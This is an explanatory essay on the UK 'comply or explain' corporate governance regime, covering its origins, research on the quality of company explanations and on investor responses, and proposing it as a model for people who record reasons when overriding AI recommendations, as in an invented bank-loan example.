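# Comply or Explain as a Model for Overriding AI Recommendations

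## What is "comply or explain", and what would it mean for AI advice?

Comply or explain is a form of regulation in which an authority publishes a standard, and the people or organisations it covers must either follow it or give reasons for not doing so. It developed in corporate governance, the arrangements by which boards direct companies and answer to shareholders. Companies listed on the London Stock Exchange have been subject to it since the early 1990s. A board may depart from any specific provision of the British governance code if it tells its shareholders that it has done so and why.

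The same rule could govern the use of AI advice. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) lists bail hearings, hospital care and hiring among the places where algorithms already assist with decisions about people. Where a person can reject an algorithm's recommendation, comply or explain would preserve that power but require the person to record a reason for doing so. This is appealing in principle because it preserves human judgement and lets somebody else check it. Companies have used a version of this arrangement for three decades.

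### How the rule began

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury to examine the financial side of corporate governance. Investors had come to distrust company accounts. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Access the report*, much of this distrust came from the sudden collapses of the wallpaper group Coloroll and the Polly Peck group, both of which had published accounts that looked healthy.

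The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) centred on a three-page Code of Best Practice. The committee wanted, for example, boards to have enough independent directors to carry weight and no single person to hold unfettered power at the top. It recommended that every listed company state in its annual report whether it complied with the Code, and identify and give reasons for any area of non-compliance. A board had to address each departure individually but did not need to comment on each item it followed.

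The Stock Exchange intended to make this statement a condition of listing, which it could enforce, if necessary, by publishing a formal censure. It would enforce only the disclosure, so a board that combined the jobs of chairman and chief executive would face no penalty from the exchange if it said so and gave its reasons. Shareholders would judge whether those reasons were good enough. The committee relied primarily on this "market-based regulation" to put its proposals into effect, and it told investors that the compliance statements gave them a ready-made agenda for their dealings with boards.

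The committee preferred a voluntary code to a statute because it thought a statute would set a minimum standard, and that boards would then be more likely to obey its letter than its spirit. A voluntary code could set the higher standard of best practice and still leave room for companies it did not fit. Smaller listed companies that could not yet meet parts of the Code could give their reasons instead. The committee also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies failed to support the Code.

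All this was a forecast. The committee wrote that it believed disclosure would prove more effective than a statutory code, but it had little experience to draw on. ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, says in its guide *Cadbury report* that the Cadbury Code is widely seen as the first of its kind.

Other countries copied the idea anyway. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that compares economic policy, covered 52 jurisdictions in its *Corporate Governance Factbook* (2025) and found that 83% had a non-binding comply-or-explain code or something close to it. Another 12% mixed binding and voluntary rules. Only China, India and the United States relied entirely on binding rules.

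The British code has since split into two layers. The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), which has applied since January 2025, requires companies to apply broad principles, and to either comply with the more specific provisions beneath them or explain why they have not.

South Africa uses a variant called "apply and explain", which its King IV Code introduced in 2016, according to SAICA's *Sustainability Snapshot* (2026). Under the current version, the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025), every organisation applies the principles, explains any recommended practice it has dropped or modified, and states whether its arrangements as a whole have achieved the intended outcomes. Even an organisation that follows every recommended practice therefore still reports on outcomes.

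### The five parts

Leaving aside the details of company law, "comply or explain" has five parts. A British provision that the chair of a board should normally leave after nine years illustrates all five.

1. There is a default. The chair goes after nine years unless the board decides otherwise.
2. There is freedom to depart from it. The board can keep the chair without asking the regulator's permission. This freedom can wither in practice: in its guidance FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026), the regulator complains that some stakeholders have turned the Code into a compliance exercise from which companies feel unable to depart.
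3. There is a stated reason. The same guidance lists what a good one contains: the background, a convincing rationale for the alternative, the risks and what the board is doing about them, and a date for returning to compliance, if there is to be one. It must also be clear and persuasive enough for an outsider to evaluate.
4. There is an audience, meaning a person or body that reads the reason and can act on it. For companies this is mainly the shareholders.
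5. There is a consequence if the reason does not persuade. Shareholders can challenge the directors, vote them out or sell their shares.

The third part, the written reason, is useful only if someone reads it and can act when the explanation is bad. These conditions are easy to overlook because the written reason is the visible part.

The standard academic definition of accountability turns on the same point. It comes from Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union. Bovens, a professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. (Bovens's "forum" is the audience in the list above.)

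Bovens's definition requires only the *possibility* of consequences. These can be as informal as bad publicity, and they need not come from the forum itself. An audit office that exposes waste, for example, usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can act on what it finds. Bovens also does not count openness alone as accountability, because an agency can publish everything about its conduct without any particular body ever scrutinising it.

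In these terms, comply or explain is a form of accountability in which actors must justify their decisions only when they depart from the default.

### A loan officer says yes

In an invented example, a self-employed electrician applies to a bank for a £12,000 loan. The bank's software estimates a 14% chance that he will fail to repay. The bank's credit committee has decided that the software should recommend refusal for anyone above 10%, so the loan officer's screen shows "refuse". She has met the electrician and knows that he missed four payments two years ago because he was in hospital, which the data doesn't show. His invoices have been steady since then, so she approves the loan.

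The 14% is a *prediction*, a system's estimate of a fact or an outcome. "Refuse" is a *recommendation*, the action the system proposes. A recommendation depends on a prediction and on a choice about how to act on it, here the committee's choice of 10% as the cut-off. The officer's approval is an *override*, a human decision that differs from the recommendation, and whatever she records to justify it is her *override reason*. Some systems might have her pick a reason from a list, while others might have her type one into an empty box.

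People often don't separate a prediction from the recommendation based on it, which makes it hard to tell what someone is disputing when they override the software. This officer is disputing the prediction. She thinks the true risk is well below 14%, because the software lacked a relevant fact. If she had accepted the 14% but approved the loan because, say, the electrician's brother had guaranteed it and the bank stood to lose very little, she would have been disputing the cut-off. The people who maintain the model need to know about the hospital stay, and the credit committee would need to know about a guarantor, but neither group can learn this from an entry that reads "officer judgement".

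The credit committee and the model's developers, who may work for an outside supplier, both shaped the default in this story. The committee chose the cut-off, and the developers determined how an application becomes a score. The officer had no part in either decision and gets a new default with each applicant. A company facing a governance code is in a better position because it can read the provisions in advance and may have commented on them (the Cadbury Committee received more than 200 written responses to its draft).

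The bank's rules determine whether she may depart from the AI's recommendation. They might, for example, let officers override it on any loan below £20,000. If she needed a manager's signature first, she would be asking permission, which differs from "comply or explain" and has different effects.

The FRC's criteria apply fairly easily to the reason she records in a loan file. In three or four sentences, she can give the background (the hospital stay), the rationale (a recovered income, with invoices attached), the risk (the illness may return) and what she has done about it (a shorter term). She could also type "customer known to branch", but that is *boilerplate*, wording that fits almost any case, so a reader learns nothing about this one. Boilerplate is a long-standing problem in company reports.

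Somebody then has to read the explanation. A company's explanation appears in a public annual report, but the loan officer's will probably stay within the bank, where the likely reader is a credit manager who reviews recent overrides once a week. If the manager finds the reason unconvincing, they can question her, stop the loan if the money has not yet left, or take away her authority to override. After thirty similar entries that are convincing, the manager might ask the developers to add a question about illness to the application form. The Cadbury Committee similarly recommended that its sponsors appoint a new committee by the end of June 1995 to examine how far companies had complied with its Code and whether the Code needed updating.

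A bank could adopt this whole arrangement tomorrow as a matter of internal policy, whatever the law may demand of firms that use AI.

### Two things it is not

Much discussion of accountable AI concerns a different kind of explanation, namely how the system reached its output. A tool from the field of explainable AI might report, after the fact, that the four missed payments raised the electrician's score the most. That helps the loan officer see which fact to check. But it explains the software's output, and comply or explain requires her to justify her own decision. A transparent model would not show the bank why its staff keep overruling it, and the bank could keep a good record of their reasons even if the model were opaque.

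Lima and colleagues argue that explanations of an AI system can make it harder to hold people to account. They suggest that a system that appears to give reasons for its decisions starts to look like something one can blame, which draws attention away from its developers. Their argument is mostly conceptual, though it draws on experiments in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Even if one doesn't accept all of it, the argument has a practical use. When a loan goes wrong, "the model flagged his payment history" explains only the model's output, and somebody still has to answer for the decision to lend. The Institute of Directors in South Africa's definition of accountability likewise requires leaders to answer for the outcomes of their responsibilities even when they have delegated them.

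Human approval is also mistaken for comply or explain. Many organisations promise that a person signs off on every decision their AI systems propose, but a signature does not show that the person looked at the file. There is good reason to worry that they did not, because people are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer with this bias could approve a hundred refusals in a row and believe they had done the job properly. Lima and colleagues observe that systems designed to work alongside human decision-makers may end up making the decisions in practice, as when hiring software determines which applications an employer reads.

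Comply or explain requires a written reason, rather than just a signature, only from someone who disagrees with the recommendation. If the loan officer had followed the AI's advice and clicked "refuse", the electrician would have been denied his loan and she would have written nothing. The rule as Cadbury designed it does not address careless agreement, which may well be the larger danger with AI advice.

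Writing reasons also takes time, and an organisation can collect thousands of them without benefiting. Whether the duty is worthwhile depends on three things. The first is whether having to write a reason changes which cases an officer overrides, or how carefully she does it. The second is whether the reasons inform someone, so that the credit manager, for example, learns about the hospital stay. The third is whether they lead to the correction of a bad loan, a careless officer, or a model that keeps rejecting applicants because they were once ill.

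## What do companies write when they depart from a code?

Companies usually write too little for an outsider to judge the decision to depart from a code. In 2020 the FRC found 74 departures from the British code in a random sample of 100 companies, and thought that only four came with a high-quality explanation. Sixteen companies had a chair who was not independent when appointed, and none explained this satisfactorily. One wrote that its non-executive directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". Another told shareholders that it had explained the matter fully when the chair was appointed, so someone reading only this year's report would not see the explanation.

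The FRC was judging companies' reports on its own code by its own standards. But academics who classified explanations more systematically, in Britain and elsewhere, had already reached similar conclusions.

### Sorting the explanations

The simplest way to classify explanations is as missing, general or specific. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) did this for 1,576 departures between 1998 and 2004 by companies in the FTSE 350, the 350 largest on the London Stock Exchange. Companies often used standard wording, and many gave no explanation, according to the survey of earlier research in Shrives and Brennan's *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (2015).

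Dutch companies' explanations look much the same. Akkermans and colleagues (2007), who studied how companies applied the Dutch code in 2004, found that many gave only generic explanations that could apply to any company. To find out which Dutch companies gave more informative explanations, Hooghiemstra (2012) scored explanations from 2005 to 2009, giving one point for no explanation, two for a generic one and four for one specific to the company. His sample had 331 observations, each covering one company in one year. Explanations were less informative at companies with weaker boards, fewer analysts following them, more dispersed shareholders and more debt.

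Two of those four factors concern the audience. A shareholder with 20% of a company has much more reason to read page 84 of its annual report than one with 0.1%. Hooghiemstra's result fits the idea that boards write better explanations when they expect somebody to read them. But the result is only a correlation, and a badly run company may both write poor explanations and fail to interest analysts.

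German evidence suggests that some companies say little in order to hide high pay. Andres and Theissen (2008) studied 150 listed companies in 2002 and 2003, when the German code recommended that companies publish each executive's pay. Companies that paid their executives more than average were less likely to comply.

### Seven characteristics

A three-way sort can't show how an explanation fails, so Shrives and Brennan, two accounting academics, scored explanations on seven characteristics, taken partly from international accounting standards and partly from earlier research on disclosure. They compared FTSE 350 companies in the first year under the 2003 version of the code (2004/5) with the first year under the 2010 version (2011/12). Excluding investment trusts and a few others left about 270 companies in each period. Between the two periods, the number of companies disclosing departures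 fell from 204 to 125, and the number of explanations they gave fell from 438 to 208.

| Characteristic | Measure | 2004/5 | 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Companies placing explanations at the start of the governance report | 54% | 63% |
| Comprehensiveness | Companies giving the provision's number together with a description of the departure | 36% | 58% |
| Originality | Copying from other companies, according to plagiarism software | Little found (32 companies, both periods together) | Same test |
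| Length | Average number of words per departure | 74 | 87 |
| Complexity | Average Flesch readability score (60 or more is standard English) | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| Complexity | Average use of the passive voice | 29% | 27% |
| Specificity | Explanations giving reasons particular to the company | 45% | 40% |
| Attestation | Auditors raising a concern | None | None |

Length counts in an explanation's favour only up to a point. The best band was 100 to 199 words, and a pilot study had convinced Shrives and Brennan that nobody could adequately explain a departure in fewer than 30. The passive voice counts against a company because it hides who made the decision. The Flesch score is calculated from the length of sentences and words, so it measures difficulty rather crudely, but scores in the low twenties are very poor.

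The test of originality covered only companies that had combined the jobs of chair and chief executive, and most of the overlap between their explanations was wording from the code itself. There was some evidence that companies reused their own explanations from year to year. The researchers thought the results were too limited to settle how much companies copy.

Attestation means an outsider has checked the statement. Auditors had to review nine provisions, and even for those they checked only whether the company had disclosed a departure, not whether its explanation was any good. Every auditor used nearly identical wording. In six cases in 2004/5 they referred to the seven provisions that the previous code had required them to review, so at least some were apparently reusing an old paragraph without checking it.

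Explanations improved mostly in form between the two periods. Companies put them in more sensible places, labelled them more often and wrote a little more. But the share of specific explanations fell, and 27% of explanations were still inadequate or missing in the second period.

The drop in specificity was confined to the smaller companies. Among the FTSE 100, specific explanations rose from 39% to 51%, while among the next 250 companies they fell from 47% to 35%. Shrives and Brennan suggest that the largest companies attract more public attention, which agrees with Hooghiemstra's finding about analysts. The second period also had less than half as many explanations, so part of the fall might have occurred because the companies whose departures were easiest to explain had started to comply.

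### One departure, explained twice

Suppose that an invented company, Calder Pumps, has kept its chair beyond nine years, which departs from Provision 19 of the British code. It could write this:

> Following careful consideration by the Nomination Committee, it was determined that the continued appointment of the Chair remains in the best interests of the Company and its shareholders.

Or it could write this:

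> We have not complied with Provision 19 since March 2025, when our chair, Ruth Hallam, completed nine years on the board. We had planned to replace her that spring, but our chief executive resigned in January and we did not want to lose both leaders within three months. Two outside candidates for chair told us they would not join until we had a new chief executive. The risk in keeping Ms Hallam is that she recruited four of our seven directors, who may be slow to challenge her. Our senior independent director, Tom Reyes, who joined before she became chair, therefore leads the search for her successor and reviews her performance every six months. The new chief executive started in September. Ms Hallam will step down at the annual meeting in May 2026.

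If both appear at the start of the governance report, they score as follows.

| Characteristic | Empty version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Good | Good |
| Comprehensiveness | No provision number, and no mention of the nine years | Provision number and description together |
| Originality | Would fit hundreds of companies | Fits only Calder Pumps |
| Length | 28 words, too brief | 131 words, in the best band |
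| Complexity | Flesch score of about 18, very difficult; its one sentence is passive | Flesch score of about 62, standard English; no passive sentences |
| Specificity | General | Specific |
| Attestation | Standard audit wording | Standard audit wording |

Real companies hardly ever write as plainly as the second version. Only two of the 438 explanations from 2004/5 and one of the 208 from 2011/12 had a Flesch score of 60 or more.

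The second version lets shareholders ask Mr Reyes how the search is going and check in May 2026 whether Ms Hallam has left. The board also has to admit in it that two candidates turned the company down and that most of the directors owe their seats to the chair. The first version contains no such admissions, and a reader might not even realise that it describes a departure from the code. If a board expects shareholders to react the same way to both versions, it has good reason to prefer the first.

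The typology works best for identifying explanations that nobody could evaluate. Its seven characteristics do not measure whether an explanation is true or whether the reason it gives is good. Calder Pumps would have received the same score if it had invented the two reluctant candidates, and a detailed, readable and wholly original explanation can still defend a bad decision.

Shrives and Brennan proposed a form that would make empty explanations harder to write. Each company would fill in a table with the provision, a summary of it, a reason specific to the company, how its alternative still secures good governance, and whether it plans to comply later. They also wanted auditors or the FRC to check that each part was included. Sweden's code already called for a similar list, made up of the rule, the reason for departing from it and the solution adopted instead. Shrives and Brennan thought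 British companies often gave only the rule.

### The regulator's verdict, 2020 to 2026

The FRC's *Corporate Governance Review 2020* (2020) was the first to cover a full year of reporting under the 2018 version of the code, and its tone was disappointed. Too many companies aimed to claim full compliance, which led to "tick-box" practices. Most companies whose chair had not been independent when appointed said they wanted to retain the chair's skills and experience, and none meaningfully justified this. Presumably every chair has skills and experience, so this reason would excuse any departure from the independence provision.

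The FRC's later complaints were similar but milder. Its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2022* (2022) welcomed greater openness about departures, but found that some companies still gave no explanation and many gave vague or boilerplate ones. The 2023 review, quoted in FM magazine's *UK FRC*, found that some companies reported when they would return to compliance without explaining why they had departed. The FRC (2024) thought that explanations "could still be improved".

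By November 2025 the regulator was more positive. Twenty-five of the 100 companies in its sample reported a departure, and the FRC (2025) found that such companies were increasingly giving clear, meaningful explanations that reflected their own circumstances. Many of the departures were easy to explain. For example, nine companies departed from the provision on audit committees, mostly for a short time and often because a change of directors had left the committee without the right members.

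It is hard to say how much the explanations had improved, because the chapter on them in the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) gives no count comparable to the four good ones out of 74 in 2020. The chapter's standards are also open to argument. It contrasts two explanations for not holding the external review of the board's performance that the code recommends at least every three years. In the weak one, the company says that an anonymous internal questionnaire was enough. In the stronger one, the company says that its external review fell due in 2021, that it postponed the review each year because so many directors were changing, and that it used a third-party survey in the meantime.

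The second is certainly more informative, but it describes a review that the company has postponed for years. It ends with a promise to decide on the best method in 2025 after taking all relevant factors into account, which commits the board to nothing. Shrives and Brennan had made a similar complaint a decade earlier about an explanation that the regulator praised as "succinct" and they considered limited and general, so even expert readers disagree about which explanations are good.

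In the first review under the 2024 code, 39 of 100 companies had departed from at least one provision, up from 25 the year before, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). Some explained the risks, what they were doing about them and whether the arrangement was temporary. But overall, the quality of explanations was "inconsistent and continues to require improvement", a less optimistic assessment than in 2025. The most common departures concerned the independence of the chair, the chair's tenure and the annual review of the board's performance. Companies have had to explain the first two for years, so unfamiliarity with the new code does little to excuse poor explanations.

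### Companies that avoid explaining

The evidence so far comes from companies that admitted to a departure. Others departed and kept quiet about it.

When companies moved to the 2018 code, the share claiming full compliance fell from 73% to 59%, according to the accountancy firm Grant Thornton's *Corporate Governance Review 2020* (2020). The FRC found that 58 out of 100 companies claimed full compliance that year, and checked their claims. Forty-three of the 58 had reported no departure from the provision on pensions. Yet they had neither brought their directors' pension contributions into line with the workforce's nor set a date for doing so, or they had not disclosed enough for anyone to tell. Grant Thornton had also found that 48 companies had a chair with more than nine years on the board, but only 31 reported it as a departure. The FRC found one chair who had been on the board for over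 20 years.

A director's years on the board are a matter of record, and a company that leaves them out of its compliance statement has entirely avoided its duty to explain. The FRC, the regulator, was still finding such cases in 2026 and warned that they make readers wonder what else in the report is inaccurate.

Hidden departures also make the number of declared departures hard to interpret. The FRC counted 73 companies with a declared departure in its 2022 review, 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The pension provision probably accounts for much of the fall after 2023. Mondaq's *Essential corporate news week ending November 4 2022* (2022) reports that declared departures from that provision had risen markedly between 2020 and 2022. By 2025, only three companies declared one. Part of the earlier rise therefore probably came from companies declaring arrangements they already had, and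 part of the later fall from companies changing them. The increase to 39 in 2026 may be partly due to the new code, just as claims of full compliance fell when the 2018 code came in. A rise in declared departures can therefore reflect greater honesty or stricter rules, and doesn't necessarily mean that governance has got worse.

Other companies avoid explaining by actually complying, even where the provision doesn't suit them. Shrives and Brennan argue that compliance is the simplest way to avoid both writing an explanation and the scrutiny that might follow. If everyone regards departures as slightly disreputable, boards may feel they can't depart, whatever the code allows. Calder Pumps could have replaced Ms Hallam in March 2025, lost its two leaders within three months, and reported full compliance in a single sentence without anyone asking it to justify the decision.

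The FRC (2026) has come round to much the same view. It blames a culture of suspicion among companies, investors and their advisers for declarations of full compliance where another arrangement would serve shareholders better. (How investors actually treat departures is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

This second problem is much harder to measure than the first. A board that complies writes nothing about the arrangement it would have preferred, so no study of explanations can count these cases. Shrives and Brennan recorded a fall in departures from 75% of companies to 47%, but this may equally reflect boards giving in to pressure or deciding that independent directors were a good idea. The FRC deals with companies constantly, so its testimony deserves some weight, but testimony alone is limited evidence. The false claims of compliance are much better documented.

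### Asking every company to explain

One remedy is to make the companies that comply write an explanation too, as "apply and explain" does. Britain already requires each company to describe how it has applied the code's broad principles, in enough detail for shareholders to evaluate.

Companies wrote a great deal in response. In 2020, 86% of the companies in the FRC's sample published a statement of their purpose, but roughly one in ten of these were marketing slogans or confused purpose with values or operations. Many reports stressed the importance of a diverse board without mentioning targets or plans for finding new directors. The FRC also found that year that many companies listed the interests of employees, customers and suppliers but did not describe how the board had considered them.

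The 2025 review praised explanations for departures but found similar weaknesses in what companies wrote about the principles. One principle requires directors to act with integrity, lead by example and promote the company's culture. Most companies in the sample did not clearly state what their directors had done about this, and the FRC called the reporting disappointing. It gave "People are central to our success" as an example of wording to cut.

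The FRC said reporting on purpose, culture and relations with shareholders had become increasingly clear over the previous five years. But it also wanted companies to write less, because so much of the material was generic or repetitive. In 2026 the FRC found that companies still too often reported what the board had reviewed, discussed or decided without explaining what had changed as a result.

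So "apply and explain" makes companies that comply explain themselves too, but the British reviews give no reason to think that it produces better explanations. The comparison is loose, because the same companies write both kinds of explanation in the same reports and the regulator doesn't score them on a common scale. Still, the wider duty might plausibly lead to more boilerplate. A company that discloses that its chair is in her tenth year has to give some reason why she is still there, whereas one reporting on whether its directors lead by example can choose which facts to give, or give none.

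## Do investors respond to the explanations?

Investors notice when companies depart from governance codes, but there is little evidence that they weigh the reasons companies give. In Britain, investors seem to forgive departures at companies whose shares have done well. In Germany, share prices did not move when companies first declared how far they complied with the national code. Some researchers have found that companies with better disclosure are worth more, but their measures of disclosure mix good explanations with plain compliance.

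### The theory of market discipline

The Cadbury Committee left it to shareholders to decide whether a company's reasons were good enough. Economists call this kind of pressure market discipline, and it works only if several things happen. At Calder Pumps, the invented company that kept its chair, Ruth Hallam, beyond nine years, a fund manager who holds shares must first read the explanation. She must then judge whether Ms Hallam is a better choice for this company than a new chair. If she isn't persuaded, she must sell the shares, vote against Ms Hallam at the annual meeting, or take the matter up with the board, which investors call engagement. Finally, the board must care enough about the lost votes or the lower share price to replace Ms Hallam or at least give better reasons next year.

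Directors who expect a hostile vote may drop a weak plan before anyone outside hears of it. A year without protest votes could therefore mean either that market discipline is working or that investors are not paying attention.

Disclosure seems to have changed conduct at American hedge funds. *Real Effects of the German Corporate Governance Code* (Ali, 2024), a doctoral thesis, reviews 24 studies of comply or explain and similar rules, including two on these funds. Brown and colleagues (2008) found that investors did not react to what funds had to disclose about their risks and conflicts of interest. But Honigsberg (2019) found that mandatory disclosure reduced misreporting and led some funds to change auditors.

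### Whether anyone reads them

A large investor has many explanations to read and little to gain from each. In the FRC's latest sample, 39 of 100 companies departed from the British code, so a fund with shares in 300 similar companies would have to read explanations from about 117 of them each year. If the fund owned 0.5% of Calder Pumps, it would bear the whole cost of looking into Ms Hallam's position and receive 0.5% of any benefit.

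There is little direct evidence on whether investors read the explanations. *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (FRC, 2012) cites 2009 research for the European Commission that raised doubts about how closely anyone monitored companies' statements.

*Governance disclosure quality and market valuation of firms in UK and Germany* (Ullah, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) offers some indirect evidence. It covers 60 large British companies and 60 German ones from 2007 to 2011. Market values were slightly lower where financial institutions held large stakes, and higher where families, individuals or other companies did. The paper suggests that institutions have less reason to watch any one company because they spread their money over many.

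The British companies with more of their shares held by large institutions also scored better on compliance and explanation, which suggests that institutions pay at least some attention. But the research did not include direct observation of institutions monitoring companies, and institutions may simply buy different kinds of company.

### Good returns excuse a lot

MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, looked at FTSE 100 companies that persistently departed from the British code. They asked whether performance affects the governance that investors will accept, whereas most researchers ask whether governance affects performance. They found a "prima facie link" between a company's share price performance and investors' tolerance of its departures. Investors appeared to rely on the share price rather than do the harder job of comparing the code's provision with the company's alternative.

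Using share prices to decide which companies to question makes some sense. A rising price is some evidence that the board knows what it is doing, and it is easy to look up. But share prices also rise for reasons unrelated to the board, and governance matters most at companies that look healthy and are not. Coloroll and Polly Peck, for example, had published healthy-looking accounts before they collapsed, so an investor who questioned only visibly struggling companies would have had little reason to question either.

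MacNeil and Li studied a small group of companies two decades ago, and their wording is cautious, but votes on executive pay offer a more recent parallel. The *2024 European AGM Season Review* (2024) by Computershare, which provides services to listed companies and their shareholders, attributes investors' softer line on British pay partly to high shareholder returns. Good results are a better reason to reward managers than to ignore a weak explanation, because pay is meant to depend on performance and a chair's independence is not.

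### Are companies that explain well worth more?

If investors weigh the reasons, companies with good explanations should be worth more than similar companies with bad ones. Arcot and Bruno, who had helped sort British explanations into missing, general and specific, came close to testing this in 2011. They argued that a company with valid and fully disclosed reasons for departing should be no different from one that complies. According to Ullah and colleagues, they found that companies that either complied fully or fully explained their departures had better operating performance.

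This suggests that a well-explained departure need not harm a company, which is encouraging for the code. But operating performance depends on how well a company runs its business, and it can be excellent even if no investor reads the annual report. Market value better reflects what investors think. Researchers usually measure it with Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets.

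Luo and Salterio (2014) scored about 650 Canadian companies on 47 items of the Canadian code. On one of their scales, a company received no points for departing without an explanation, one for complying and two for describing an alternative arrangement. Ullah and colleagues used a scale from 1 (no explanation) to 5 (a detailed, company-specific explanation), and Ali applied the same scale to 2,857 explanations from 106 German companies.

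| Study | Sample | Outcome | Link with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Salterio | About 650 Canadian companies, 2006 | Tobin's Q | Positive, statistically significant |
| Ullah and colleagues | 60 British companies, 2007–2011 | Tobin's Q | +0.015 per point, significant |
| Ullah and colleagues | 60 German companies, 2007–2011 | Tobin's Q | +0.039 per point, not significant |
| Ali | 106 German companies, 2015–2018 | Tobin's Q | −0.124 per point, not significant |
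| Ali | The same 106 companies | Return on equity | −2 percentage points per point, significant |

The British companies had an average Q of 0.51, so one extra point was associated with a market value about 3% higher relative to assets. The German estimate is larger, but so imprecise that the true figure could be zero or several times the British result. These figures don't really support the inference by Ullah and colleagues that disclosure matters more to investors in Britain, where ownership is more dispersed, than in Germany.

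The two German samples are also hard to compare. Ali gives the same formula for Tobin's Q as Ullah and colleagues, yet one paper reports an average of 1.90 and the other 0.61. Different years and companies might explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

A more basic problem is that companies complying with everything also score 5. At least half of the British scores were 5, and many of those companies presumably had nothing to explain. Ullah and colleagues read their result as evidence that investors value both compliance and good explanations, but compliance alone could produce it.

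Suppose that 60 companies comply fully, 10 depart for specific reasons and 30 depart for generic ones. Investors ignore every explanation, and value the compliers at a Q of 0.55 and everyone else at 0.50. The compliers and the specific explainers all score 5, and their average Q is 0.543. The generic explainers score 2, and their average Q is 0.50. Q therefore rises by 0.014 per point of score, which is very close to the actual British result, even though investors in the example ignore the explanations.

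The Canadian scale has a similar weakness. Its positive result could come entirely from the difference between companies that complied and companies that departed without explanation. Companies also received credit for describing an alternative, however poor the description.

Ali ran a fairer test by counting generic and specific explanations separately. Among large companies, those that gave more explanations of either type had a lower Tobin's Q, and the difference was similar for both types. If investors rewarded good reasons, the difference should have been smaller for specific explanations. Ali suggests that the market may prefer compliance to any kind of explanation.

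This evidence is weak. Ali made thirty such comparisons, across five types of explanation, three groups of companies and two outcomes. Three were significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. The negative link between the combined score and return on equity was also no longer significant when Ali used a simpler scale.

### Better companies may simply explain better

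Even a strong correlation between good explanations and company value would not show that the explanations raise the value. A well-organised board may both write clear explanations and run the business well, so investors could be paying for the management and ignoring the explanations. High value can also lead to better explanations, because a highly valued company can more easily afford good advisers and attract good directors.

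Trouble at a company can distort the figures in the other direction. Calder Pumps kept Ms Hallam because its chief executive had resigned. If its shares fell that year, a researcher would record an excellent explanation alongside a low valuation, and might conclude that investors dislike such explanations. Ali acknowledges that a similar effect could explain the results for large companies in the thesis.

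Researchers try to correct for these problems statistically. Ullah and colleagues found signs of them in their data and switched to a method that accounts for each company's past valuation and lasting characteristics. The British estimate then fell by about a third, from 0.023 to 0.015. Such methods help, but they depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

Two German studies that Ali compares show how much the correction can matter. Drobetz and colleagues (2004) found that companies with better governance ratings had higher market values, but they made no correction. They also built the ratings from a questionnaire that only 91 of 253 companies returned, and well-governed companies may have been more willing to reply. Stiglbauer (2010) made a correction in a study of 100 companies and found no significant link.

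### What share prices did

An event study avoids some of these difficulties. The researcher compares a company's share price just before and after an announcement, then subtracts the change expected without it. A company's general quality hardly changes in a few days, so an unusual movement probably reflects the news.

Mahr, Nowak and Rott (2016), in *The (Ir)relevance of Disclosure of Compliance with Corporate Governance Codes*, found that German companies' first declarations of compliance had no effect on the value of individual companies or of the market as a whole, although many people had expected the market to react. According to Ali's account of the study, later changes in how far companies complied also made no difference to long-run share performance.

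The researchers also asked foreign institutional investors to assess the explanations for the most common departures. The investors considered only a fraction of the explanations reasonable. So they could judge the explanations when asked, even though share prices showed no sign that the market was doing so unprompted.

Share prices may have stayed flat for other reasons. Investors may already have known how a company's board worked and learned nothing new from the declaration, or their reaction may have been too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements. The study also tested announcements of compliance more than the quality of explanations, because the German code did not yet contain a full duty to explain.

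Other German researchers disagree about whether compliance itself matters. In a sample of 61 companies, Goncharov and colleagues (2006) found that investors placed a higher value on those that complied more. Kaspereit and colleagues (2015) found that following one more recommendation, out of about 80, was associated with a 0.17 percentage point fall in the return shareholders required. But Stiglbauer and Velte reviewed ten years of German research and concluded that compliance had not been shown to increase company value. Even the favourable results are based only on how much companies complied, with no credit for departing from a recommendation for a good reason.

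### When any departure counts against a company

Investors may also make the opposite mistake and punish every departure, whatever the explanation. Proxy advisers, firms that advise shareholders how to vote, are often suspected of encouraging this. They should save investors reading time, since one adviser can study Calder Pumps on behalf of hundreds of funds. But an adviser that covers hundreds of meetings needs rules it can apply quickly. A rule such as "vote against any chair who has served more than nine years" requires only a date, so Calder Pumps would get the same result whether it gave its specific explanation or its empty one.

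In March 2026 the FRC complained of a culture of suspicion towards departures, and its chief executive, Richard Moriarty, said that a well-reasoned explanation was "not a red flag". In guidance published the same day, the FRC told shareholders and proxy advisers not to favour strict compliance over effective governance. It encouraged them to adopt voting policies that treat departures positively and allow for a company's alternative arrangement and its reasons.

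The IR Society's *FRC's latest review of corporate governance reporting* (2024) reports that the FRC had made a similar appeal sixteen months earlier. The repetition suggests that the first appeal had not solved the problem. Declared departures rose later in 2026, but this is weak evidence that the second appeal worked, because companies had already begun to publish their annual reports when the guidance appeared.

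The guidance contains no voting figures, so it is hard to know how often investors punish a well-explained departure. KPMG was less concerned in *moving away from comply or else* (2024). It thought that companies which chose not to comply had generally done so without fear of an unreasonable backlash. But companies that did fear one would probably have complied, so they would not be in that group. Grant Thornton's *FTSE 350 Boards Embrace Governance as Compliance Levels Climb* puts the share of FTSE 350 companies claiming full compliance at 69% in 2025, up from 65% a year earlier, but doesn't show why they complied. A better test would compare the votes for chairs who had served equally long but whose companies had given explanations of different quality.

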